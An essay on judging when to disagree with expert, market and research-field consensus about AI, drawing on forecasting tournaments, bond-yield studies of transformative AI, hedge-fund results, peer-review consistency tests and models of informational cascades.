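The most striking surprise, on LEAP's mathematics question, is also the hardest to grade. In August and September 2025, the experts' median forecast was 10% for the end of 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. LEAP reports that a quarter of them gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers.

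Panelists with high forecasts cited that summer's Olympiad gold medals, rising FrontierMath scores, and Hassabis's remark, which press reports linked to the Navier–Stokes problem. They mostly thought that modest improvements to existing models, combined with proof-checking software and human collaborators, would be enough. Panelists with low forecasts replied that a gifted teenager can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a prize problem can take a whole career. They added that AI still solved fewer than one in ten of the hardest FrontierMath problems, and several expected that entirely new kinds of model would be needed. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

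Fifteen months after that statement, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) solved the problem by proving that the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down. It included a version of the proof that can be checked by computer. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, and on 1 September it set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. Up to 10,000 copies worked at once, for about 88 hours in all. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at the company. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a computer-checked proof of a second prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI.

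If a panel gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, that is only weak evidence that the panel is badly calibrated, because such events should happen sometimes. Two solutions are stronger evidence. If solutions arrived independently, at a rate that gave a 10% chance of at least one by the end of 2027, the chance of two or more by then would be only about 0.5%. The true figure should be higher, because a model that can solve one such problem is more likely to solve another, but hardly anyone on the panel can have thought it likely that there would be two solutions by the end of 2026.

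The optimists' reasons were only partly right. In January 2025 Hassabis spoke of a year or a year and a half, and the solution came after 20 months. People who relied on his remark were right about the problem and nearly right about the date, but wrong about the company. Brown's comment suggests that even researchers with access to the model did not expect the result a week before it came. The pessimists' argument that AI would not solve such problems because it could only recombine known techniques looks much weaker.

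However, the question's rules may still settle 2027 in the pessimists' favor. Murphy and colleagues require credible reports by the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that humans have found one and say AI helped them substantially. In the second case, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably indispensable. If the Clay Institute makes no such report, the answer is "no".

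The two-year wait that Mayland noticed rules out recognition before September 2028. The Clay Mathematics Institute also requires that a qualifying outlet publish the solution and that mathematicians generally accept it, so the wait will be longer if OpenAI's own website does not qualify. The one earlier prize was awarded more than seven years after publication, and a similar delay here would run past 2030.

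An earlier "yes" is conceivable because the rules require only a report, not a prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's announcement, described the problem as "apparently" settled. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, still refers to "claims" about Navier–Stokes and defends the "unhurried" pace of evaluation. A strict judge would probably not count either as a report that AI has found a solution.

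A low forecast for 2027 could therefore reflect either doubts about AI or knowledge of the rules. The 2040 forecast makes it easier to tell which, since AI would have until about 2038 to find and publish a proof. A quarter of the experts still gave 30% or less, and a tenth gave 10% or less. The rules cannot explain answers that low, so these experts mostly misjudged what AI would be able to do.

Forecasters outside the panel did not expect it either. The Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) sets no waiting period in its title, and in late 2025 the 230 people who had answered it gave a 38% chance. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) required AI to work alone and a mathematics journal to publish the proof. Its median answer was December 2035, from only 17 people.

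### Forecasts that events overtook within weeks

LEAP has also asked about nearer dates. One question in its survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026 used an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the longest software task a model can complete with an 80% success rate. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

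On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that, with more than seven months of 2026 left, AI had already passed the public's forecast and covered about 85% of the increase that the experts expected by December.

The experts may have expected roughly steady growth. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December means doubling about every seven months. Assuming a doubling every four months would have given a forecast of about 6.4 hours from the same starting point. The disagreement is mainly over which stretch of the past to extend, and "follow the trend" doesn't specify one. METR's figures also arrive in jumps, when it tests a new model, so one early jump does not prove that the year's average pace was faster.

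Forecasts from an earlier round proved wrong even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 that included forecasts of the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

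The experts' error looks smaller in light of a reader's comment on that report. The test set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. Before GPT-5.2, the best models had each solved one problem, but not all the same one, for a total of three. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that none of those models had solved. The share of problems solved by at least one model therefore rose from 20% to 33%, while the best single score rose from 7% to 33%. The experts were still wrong about the question they answered, but AI capabilities improved less than the rise in the best score suggests.

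### What a dissenter may infer

Forecasters have underestimated AI capabilities one to three years ahead more often than they have overestimated them. The exceptions are few, and the clearest are SWE-bench Verified and Steinhardt's test of image classifiers. The recent record therefore supports a researcher who expects faster progress than the consensus, so one who expects slower progress needs a better reason.

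This record covers a single run of rapid progress, though, and most of the questions measure different aspects of it. If progress had stalled in 2023, the same forecasters might now look too optimistic. Forecasters can also learn from published mistakes, and anyone who keeps correcting for an error the panel has already fixed will overshoot. So far they do not seem to have learned enough, since LEAP's experts still gave low forecasts in the winter and spring after the Forecasting Research Institute published the tournament's AI results in September 2025.

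Anyone who has read these studies can correct for a general lean in the consensus, so doing so does not give a researcher an edge. Suppose the researcher who said 40% on the mathematics question got that figure by raising the panel's 10%, on the grounds that forecasters usually underestimate AI. The forecast would have been good, but it would show no special understanding of mathematics or AI. To find out whether they have any, researchers can score their forecasts against the trend line and against a consensus already adjusted upwards, which is much harder to beat than the published median.

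The record on benchmark forecasts doesn't carry over to forecasts of AI's effects on society. Forecasters greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern by a wide margin, but those are only two questions. The green technology forecasts also suggest that people can overestimate how quickly a technology will spread when it depends on factories and costs. A researcher who predicts mass unemployment or a public backlash by 2028 cannot defend the forecast by pointing to benchmarks that rose faster than expected.

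Suppose the field gives a 40% chance of AI that outperforms people at most work by 2040, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if that happens, so the combined chance of catastrophe is 4%. If the field has underestimated progress and the first figure should be 80%, the combined chance rises to 8%. A researcher who puts it at 30% still has to explain why the second figure should be nearly 40%, and the field's forecasting record does not help with that. Faster progress might raise the second figure by leaving less time for safety work, but that claim needs its own support.

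People who agree about benchmarks can also disagree about what they imply. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. An important part of their disagreement is about how much a high benchmark score reveals about progress towards AGI. Another year of accurate benchmark forecasts from either of them would not resolve that.

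These studies are even less useful to the sceptic who gives interpretability a 2% chance on the hidden-aims test. They graded forecasts about AI's capabilities, its revenue and public opinion of it, but not about whether alignment research succeeds. The nearest case is Steinhardt's image-classifier benchmark, where progress towards a safety goal was slower than forecasters expected, but one benchmark from 2022 is weak evidence. If 30 colleagues give a median of 30%, their record is no good reason to raise or lower that figure.

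## When to disagree with financial markets about AI

Investors who misjudge something lose money, and anyone who spots their mistake can profit from it, whereas experts usually lose nothing by giving a poor answer to a survey. On some questions, a market price therefore deserves more trust than a survey median. A researcher who disagrees with a market price should first work out whether their question is one of these.

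### How trading corrects a price

Suppose a share sells for $100 and a trader can tell that it is worth $120. The trader has a reason to keep buying, which pushes the price up, until the price is close to $120. If the share is worth only $80, the trader can sell it short by borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later for less, and such sales push the price down. In both cases the trader makes money from trades that move the price closer to what the share is worth. According to the efficient-market hypothesis, enough people do this that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by using that information.

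Traders sometimes work out things that nobody has published. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give an example from 1954, when shares in lithium producers rose 461% after news of hydrogen bomb tests, although the government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium. Shares in producers of other candidate metals stayed flat. An efficient price can still be far from the truth, but nobody can tell in advance whether it is too high or too low.

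Alpha Architect (2026) summarises a BlackRock study of over 3,000 US companies a year from 2004 to 2024. Companies with high share prices relative to their book value produced more cash the following year, even after controlling for current profits. Over time, share prices became a better guide to future revenue but a worse one to profit margins, probably because investors can easily buy data on revenue, such as card payments and web traffic. Of 20 popular data products in 2021, 12 were clearly about revenue and only one was about costs.

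Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in 1980 why market prices can't reflect all available information. Collecting information takes time and money. If prices already reflected all of it, nobody could earn back the cost of collecting it, so nobody would collect it and prices couldn't reflect it. Prices must therefore stay wrong by enough for the people who investigate to recoup their costs. This gives alignment researchers some hope of an edge, because they already read papers and test models for their job, while an investor would have to pay for the same knowledge, although investment funds can hire AI researchers too.

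In 1997, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny gave another reason that market errors can persist, which they called "limits of arbitrage". Professional traders mostly invest other people's money. If a trader bets against an error and the error grows, clients see a loss and may withdraw their money, forcing the trader to close the bet just when it looks most attractive. Traders who foresee this bet less in the first place. An error is exploitable if someone who sees it can gain by acting on it, so an error that takes ten years to correct may not be exploitable even if many traders see it.

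### The interest-rate argument

In January 2023, Chow and colleagues argued that real interest rates (rates adjusted for inflation) were the best guide to investors' expectations about AI. Share prices are harder to interpret because fast growth could raise both company profits and interest rates, and higher rates make distant profits worth less today.

Their argument starts from a person deciding whether to save. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later, because extra money will then matter less to them. They also have less reason to save if they expect to be dead. In either case borrowers have to offer a higher rate to attract savings. The standard formula is

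r = ρ + δ + g/σ

where

- r is the real interest rate per year;
- ρ is impatience, or how much less people value a benefit for each year they wait;
- δ is the yearly probability of extinction;
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person;
- σ is people's willingness to move spending from one year to another when the interest rate changes. Economists call it the elasticity of intertemporal substitution.

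(In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of the argument, Chow and colleagues include δ in ρ.)

If ρ = 1%, δ = 0 and σ = 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 1% + 2% = 3%. If people come to expect growth of 10%, the rate rises to 11%. If they still expect 2% growth but see an 8% chance of extinction each year (δ = 8%), the rate is also 1% + 8% + 2% = 11%. A high rate could therefore mean that investors expect either abundance or disaster, but a low rate seems to rule out both expectations.

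The size of the effect depends heavily on σ, which economists usually put between 0.2 and 2. The same jump in growth raises the rate from 2% to 6% at σ = 2, but from 5% to 21% at σ = 0.5.

Both parts of the argument have some support. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth over the next ten years or more. The evidence about death comes from individuals in Malawi, who saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their expected lives. But no country in these data has grown at close to 30% a year, and nobody has observed how a bond market behaves when investors fear extinction.

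At the end of 2022, the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues built a simple model to estimate how much higher it would have been if investors had expected transformative AI. They assumed an 85% chance that such AI would bring 30% annual growth and a 15% chance that it would cause extinction.

| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
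|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Chow and colleagues concluded that investors saw very little chance of transformative AI within ten years. If their model is right, that conclusion is fairly safe, since a 6.5-point rise in real interest rates would be hard to miss. The model is much less useful for smaller probabilities. The 30-year real rate rose by two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues thought was probably due to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policy. An extra half point from a 10% chance of transformative AI would be impossible to pick out.

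Bond prices also reflect a narrower range of expectations than most AI forecasts do. They depend on how much people expect to consume and whether they expect to be alive, but not directly on what AI can do. The researcher who gave AI a 40% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem wasn't disagreeing with the bond market, because AI could solve one without making anybody much richer.

### Why rates might stay low anyway

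Chow and colleagues estimated that a three-percentage-point rise in long-term rates would reduce the value of US government bonds by about $1 trillion. If investors were overlooking a potential loss that large, a trader who saw it could make a fortune by shorting long-term bonds. Several things could stop traders from doing so, or keep rates low even if traders expected a great deal from AI.

A short seller who expects extinction profits only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the winnings, which won't happen if a dangerous system takes over within days. Borrowing avoids this problem because the borrower gets the money first. Chow and colleagues imagine somebody who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at no interest. That person expects to repay $5 on average and could spend the $10 on safety research today. But banks lend according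 to income and collateral, so a few thousand worried people could not borrow enough to move interest rates.

How few traders hold the view also matters, because prices depend on how much money is traded on each opinion. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds when Chow and colleagues wrote, so a handful of small investors who took AI seriously would have no visible effect on rates. If enough large investors did, rates would rise even if most people ignored AI entirely.

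Those who do make the bet have to pay to keep it open, because a short seller owes the bond's owner the interest and must put up collateral. They could also lose money before rates rise. If a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds falls in price by about 20% for each point that rates rise, a three-point rise would earn the short seller about 60%. But if rates fall by one point first, the short seller loses about 20%, or about 60% if they borrowed to triple the bet. They could run out of money years before their prediction about AI comes true.

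The most damaging objection to the theory is that growth may not reach the people whose saving sets the interest rate. If AI makes a few owners rich while most people fear for their wages, most people have good reason to save more. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy investors count for more in the market, and that 30% growth could hardly happen without broad benefits. But Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which people gain unequally from AI. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The simple formula would give a rate of about 12%.

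Uncertainty about growth also lowers interest rates, because people save more when they might end up poor. In the simplest version, with σ = 1, the rate falls by half the variance of growth. If the standard deviation of growth is 20 percentage points, the variance is 0.2² = 0.04 and the rate falls by two points. A standard deviation of 40 points would be needed to cancel the eight-point rise in the worked example, so uncertainty alone probably cannot explain low rates if investors expect 10% growth.

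### What bond yields did when new models came out

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so economists have also looked at how they change when news about AI arrives. In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields, the returns buyers of the bonds will earn, around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading laboratories released models. Under the simple theory, yields should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth or more danger. Yields instead fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least three weeks.

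*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, July 2026) extended the study to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, and again found that long-term yields fell. If releases had no connection with yields, a movement this large within 15 trading days either side of a release would occur about 4% of the time. Within 30 trading days either side, the figure was 13%, which is not strong evidence. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their AGI date earlier, and showed no clear change around the other 13.

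Bonds with no direct link to AI companies moved, which Andrews and Farboodi take as a sign that investors, on the whole, take transformative AI seriously. But it is hard to say what investors concluded. In the standard model, the average release either lowered the annual consumption growth they expected by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance they saw of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 percentage points. Either change would be odd, because forecasters decided at the same time that AI was advancing faster.

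Other explanations are compatible with investors being optimistic. Maresca proposes that wealth moves towards people who own risky assets, leaving buyers of safe bonds with worse prospects. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that growth makes government debt safer. They cite official US estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth would do the reverse, so good news about AI would make bonds more attractive and lower their yields. Andrews and Farboodi found little lasting change in the cost of insuring against a US default, which counts against the simplest form of this explanation. None of these accounts obviously explains Daniel Björkegren's finding, in *Market Beliefs about Open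 vs. Closed AI* (2025), that yields fell when companies released closed models but rose when companies released models that anyone could download.

The recent rise in interest rates may not mean that investors have come to expect short timelines. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed, which has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In the three-day windows around AI releases, this rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, depending on the method, so the rise happened at other times. Investors may also learn about AI between releases, which these windows would miss.

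These results weaken the original argument. If good news about AI can lower yields, then low yields do not show that investors expect little from AI, and a future rise would not show that they had changed their minds. For now, bond prices give a researcher little reason to abandon a forecast of fast growth and no reason to become more confident in one.

### People who traded on early AI views

Few people have left a public record of trading on their views about AI. Chow and colleagues mention that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written about shorting 30-year government bonds, but they give no dates or returns. Such a trade could have done very well for reasons unrelated to AI. Somebody who bet against long-term inflation-linked bonds at the start of 2022 would have gained roughly 40% by December, probably because of inflation, war and central banks.

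The best-known case is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in a widely read 2024 essay series that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He then started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, to invest on that view. The fund peaked near $45 billion, according to Insider Monkey's *Situational Awareness Stock Portfolio*. It had bought many of its AI investments with borrowed money. When its AI investments fell in value in July 2026, its lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell much of its public stock portfolio to Citadel, a larger investment firm.

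BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) gives the results that the fund reported to investors, a 65% loss after fees between July and September and an 88.5% gain for the year to the end of September. These figures imply that the fund had grown to more than five times its January value by the end of June, since 5.39 × 0.35 is about 1.885. A client who invested in January had therefore nearly doubled their money by the end of September, while one who backed the same opinion about AI at the end of June had lost about two thirds of it.

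Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund would now take risks more carefully: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." But Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that he is considering trading with borrowed money again.

The July losses are poor evidence that Aschenbrenner was wrong about AI. An investor with the same view and no debts could have waited for prices to recover. The earlier gains are also weak evidence that he was right. Borrowing enlarges gains as well as losses, and many AI investments rise together, so ten successful AI shares in one good year may amount to a single successful bet. The proper comparison is with an investor who borrowed as much to buy a broad group of AI shares.

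Even that comparison takes a long time to become informative. Suppose an investor's true advantage over such a group averages 10 percentage points a year, which would be extraordinary, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 40 points. After T years, the average gap has a standard error of 40/√T points, so it takes 64 years for the 10-point advantage to reach twice the standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out luck.

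A single good year is weak evidence of skill. Suppose a skilled investor who makes large AI bets has a 30% chance of doubling their money in a year, and an unskilled one who makes equally large bets has a 15% chance. A doubling is then twice as likely if the investor is skilled, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. If 5% of such investors are skilled, a doubling raises the odds of skill from 1:19 to 2:19, or from 5% to just under 10%. The probability should be lower still for an investor who drew attention only because of the gain, since losers attract less attention.

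### Could someone have profited by now?

A researcher who disagrees with a market should ask whether someone who held the same view could have profited by now, and whether anyone tried. Suppose the researcher thinks that a chipmaker's sales will double next year and that its share price does not reflect this. Anyone who agrees can buy the shares today and will know within a year whether it worked. Thousands of well-paid analysts look for exactly this kind of error. The researcher should assume that the price is about right unless they know something specific that the analysts probably do not, such as how much computing power a new training method needs. (Laboratory staff who know such things from their work may not be allowed to trade on them.)

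Traders can bet on a forecast of 30% growth by 2040 by selling long-term bonds short, but they might have to wait ten years, and Maresca's model suggests that they could lose money even if the growth came. An investor who agreed with the forecast might reasonably have done nothing, so the lack of rich people who made this bet is only slight evidence against the forecast. A prediction market that limits each bet to a few hundred dollars can also stay wrong for months, because correcting it may earn too little to be worth a trader's time. Metaculus does not let its users bet money at all.

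If people did try the trade, the reasons for their results matter more than the results. Losses from shorting bonds are little evidence about AI if rates fell because of a recession, but if the losses came while AI was bringing rapid growth, then growth does not affect interest rates the way the short sellers expected. If the trade is cheap, quick and open to the researcher, they should also ask why they have not made it themselves. Somebody who claims to be 90% sure but would not risk a month's salary at even odds may be less sure than they say.

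The sceptic who gives interpretability a 2% chance of succeeding on the hidden-aims test cannot trade on that view, because no share price falls when an interpretability method fails. Market prices are therefore no evidence for or against it. The sceptic has to ask instead whether other researchers had the means and motive to find the supposed error in the consensus.

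## Judging whether a research field has missed something

Traders can profit from spotting a wrong price, but a researcher who finds a mistake in their field's consensus may get a well-known paper or nothing, depending on what colleagues, journals and funders reward.

### Efficient, exploitable and adequate

Yudkowsky, in his book on inadequate equilibria, separates three properties that people often treat as one.

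A field's opinion can be efficient in the same sense as a share price, meaning that an outsider can't predict which way it is wrong. Hundreds of groups have trained image classifiers with standard methods, so an outsider probably can't tell whether the usual estimate of how much more data would help is too high or too low. The published forecasts of AI benchmarks were less efficient, because anyone who knew that earlier ones had been too low could guess that the next ones would be too.

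In research, the reward for acting on an exploitable error is usually a publication, a job or a grant. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that set records on standard tests of language processing. Applying it to a familiar problem was an easy way to get a paper, and by the middle of 2019 researchers had tried nearly all the straightforward applications. By contrast, someone who notices that a whole field relies on a poor statistical method may be right, but they can't turn the insight into publications if journals expect the usual method.

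A field is adequate at a task, for a given amount of effort, if its members have already taken the obvious opportunities to do the task with that much effort. Machine learning may be adequate at finding month-long experiments that would produce widely cited papers but inadequate at rechecking famous results, even when each check takes a week.

Yudkowsky uses a simple model to explain how a field full of hard-working people can be inadequate. Suppose some researcher will take up any visible project that would earn two citations per day of work, and some funder will support any project that brings enough prestige for the money. Every project that meets both conditions gets done. A project that would save many lives but bring few citations could still go ahead if funders cared about lives, because it would need only one researcher willing to give up citations. But if funders care only about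 prestige and the project brings none, that researcher can't get funding. A single funder who cares about lives doesn't solve the problem either, because they may not find a qualified researcher.

### Why a field can stay wrong

Yudkowsky traces such failures to three causes, and one of his medical examples involves all three. Some newborn babies can't digest food and have to be fed through a vein. For decades the fat in American formulas came from soybean oil, which has a different mix of fats from breast milk. In one trial, 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with four of 42 who switched to fish oil. Yet in 2012 only one hospital in the country could supply the fish-oil formula.

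A field can miss something because the people who make a decision may not be the ones who benefit from it. A large study confirming an effect could have persuaded doctors, but the scientists who ran it would have gained little, because journals and universities give most of the credit to whoever reports an effect first.

A field can also miss something because of asymmetric information, where one side knows something the other cannot check. In a common example from economics, the seller of a used car knows it is sound and worth $10,000, but a buyer who can't tell offers only $8,000 to allow for hidden faults, so honest sellers leave the market. A doctor who understood the chemistry of fats was in a similar position to the honest seller, because most listeners couldn't distinguish the doctor's warning from any other alarming medical claim.

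The last cause is a bad equilibrium, in which everyone would be better off if they all changed course but nobody gains by changing alone. Scientists send their best work to prestigious journals because hiring committees value those journals, and the committees value them because the best work appears there. An editor who insisted on larger, confirmed studies would lose submissions to rivals. Whole editorial boards have occasionally resigned together and started new journals, but that takes a lot of coordination.

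Anyone can find one of these causes in almost any field, so finding one proves little. Yudkowsky recommends checking what else the explanation implies. For example, if the babies kept dying because their parents didn't care much about them, few parents would have gone to great trouble for them. But some drove for hours every month to buy the fish-oil formula in another state.

### Would someone have tried it already?

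In 2021 a researcher in language processing turned the efficient-market hypothesis into a rule of thumb for choosing projects. If an idea is fairly obvious and the tools for it have existed for about three years, then somebody has probably tried it already or it doesn't work. An idea is more promising if the tools are a few months old, if it needs data that nobody else has, or if it combines insights that few people share. The same researcher thought that if the authors of a typical language-processing paper had never written it, somebody else would have published something very similar within a year or two. (The rule dates from before AI agents could run routine experiments on their own. For ideas that need only code and computing power, a few months may now be long enough.)

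John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that fields correct themselves much less reliably than markets. A few competent traders with enough money can correct a price even if everyone else misses the error, but a scientific theory becomes the accepted one only when most members of the field recognise that it is better. If seeing the flaw in the accepted theory takes mathematics that most of them never learned, the theory survives until an experiment refutes it in a way they can all follow. Somebody who knows the mathematics should expect to find such errors, and only has to be better than the typical member of the field.

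Some readers objected that ordinary products have the same problem, since a better product sells only if shoppers can tell that it is better. That seems right, but it suggests that product markets are also slow to correct errors, and doesn't show that research fields correct theirs quickly. A stronger objection was that a scientist can earn prestige by taking up a neglected theory and explaining it well, which gives scientists a reason to correct the field.

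The statistician Radford Neal answered the three-year rule with cases from his own areas of research:

| Method | First available | Taken up | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain Monte Carlo, which does hard probability calculations by random sampling | Early 1950s, in physics | About 1990, by Bayesian statisticians | About 40 years |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a version that is often much faster | 1987, in physics | After 2010, by statisticians | More than 20 years |
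| Low-density parity-check codes, which protect messages from errors in transmission | 1963 | After 1996, when researchers found how well they worked | 33 years |

A leading statistics journal published a general form of the first method in 1970, but Bayesian statisticians ignored it for 20 years. Neal started using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for neural networks in 1992 and found it hundreds or thousands of times faster than simpler methods on many problems. He gave talks and wrote a book about it, but few other statisticians used it until he published a review in 2010. Textbooks on codes stated for years that no practical design was likely to come close to the limit Claude Shannon proved in 1948. In 1996 Neal and David MacKay came very close with a slight variation on the 1963 design. Another design, turbo codes, had done about as well a few years earlier.

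Neal chose cases in which the neglected idea turned out to be good, so they don't show how often that happens. Slow computers probably explain some of the earlier delay. But in all three cases somebody had already tried the idea and published it, and other people took decades to notice how they could use it. This fits Wentworth's claim that a field is slow to accept a good idea. The rule's author suggested that nobody had expected these ideas to work. Neal replied that he thought nobody had even considered Markov chain Monte Carlo, because the people who knew the method from physics didn't know what problems the statisticians had.

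A researcher with a seemingly new idea should search neighbouring fields, where it may have another name. They should also treat "nobody uses this" as much weaker evidence against the idea than "twenty groups tried this and gave up".

### How noisy a field's judgments are

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where committees of reviewers decide which papers to accept. If committees judged papers reliably, they would reject few good ones. NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, has twice tested their reliability by sending a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees.

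*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results of the 2014 test. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The 2021 test was larger, with 882 papers, but the result was similar. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. On average, each accepted 22.7%. If they had accepted that share at random, they would have disagreed on about 35% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), so they did better than chance but were far from consistent. They agreed least about which papers were best. One picked out 29 for special attention and the other 25, with only three in common. Co-authors disagreed over which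 of their joint papers was better about a third of the time.

Cortes and Lawrence also followed the 2014 papers over the next seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no detectable correlation with later citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This may be slightly too harsh, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect, and because citations partly reflect fashion.

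Two newer studies examine ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, used reviewers' first ratings to simulate a second set of reviewers, who would have accepted 56% of the same papers in 2023 but only 47% in 2027. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimates that two committees would have disagreed about 20–25% of ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Huang used the final ratings, which reviewers give after discussing the paper, and Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in those. The largest drop in their simulation also came in 2027, after Huang's data end.

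Discussion makes reviewers agree more without necessarily making them more accurate. At ICLR in 2025, the correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after discussion. But in the NeurIPS test, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely changed, from 0.575 to 0.586. Reviewers moved closer to the people they talked to but hardly any closer to the other committee. When everybody on a research team shares a view, their agreement may partly reflect their discussions with each other rather than the view's accuracy.

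The ICLR simulation also roughly shows how much to read into a rejection. Its reviewers accept 32% of papers, and in 2027 only 58.5% of those belonged in the best 32%. A randomly chosen paper's chance of belonging there therefore falls from 32% to about 20% if reviewers reject it. That is no reason to abandon the idea, but the rejection also doesn't suggest that the reviewers failed to understand a good one.

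Noise in peer review can get a good paper rejected, but it can't keep a whole field wrong for decades, because authors resubmit and other groups have the same idea. A lasting error requires reviewers to share a blind spot, and comparing two committees from the same field can't detect one. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by counting references would agree and still choose badly.

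Li (2026), in *Merit or networks?*, used a language model to rate the ideas in 6,208 economics working papers without showing it the authors' names. Of the top 1% of ideas, 57% reached one of the five leading journals, but Li could not match 17.5% to any ranked journal. Among papers with ideas rated only "fair", 14.1% of those by the best-connected authors reached the top five journals, compared with 1.9% of those by unconnected authors. So good ideas do get lost, and connections help mediocre ones. But the model had learned to rate ideas from the journals' past choices, so it would have given a low rating to an idea that economists as a whole undervalue.

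### Agreement based on very little evidence

A field can also share a mistake because its members copied one another. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) describe informational cascades, situations in which it makes sense for people to follow those who chose before them, whatever their own evidence suggests.

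This example uses the simple model in Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. Researchers decide one after another whether to join a new line of research, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each runs a pilot study that gives the right answer 70% of the time. They can see earlier researchers' choices but not their pilot results.

Ann's pilot is positive, so she joins. Bob can tell from her choice that her pilot was positive. If his own pilot is positive too, he joins. If it is negative, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.

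Carol sees that both of them joined. If the research is good, the chance of both joining was 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595. If it is bad, the chance was 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195. The first figure is about three times the second, so Carol gives the research a 75% chance of being good. A negative pilot of her own would only lower that to 57%, so she joins whatever her pilot shows.

Because Carol would have joined anyway, later researchers learn nothing from her choice, and each of them faces the same decision she did. The evidence is no stronger after 100 people have joined than after two. In this model, a field ends up agreeing on the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. If all 100 had published their pilots, the majority result would almost certainly have been right.

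This kind of agreement is fragile. Suppose somebody publishes a negative result from an experiment that is right 80% of the time. The 75% probability falls to 43%, and newcomers have a reason to pay attention to their own pilots again. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, prove that a group can also avoid lasting errors if its members sometimes ignore everyone else and act only on their own evidence. Ideally, the person in position t does this with a probability proportional to 1/t, so early members do it often and later members rarely.

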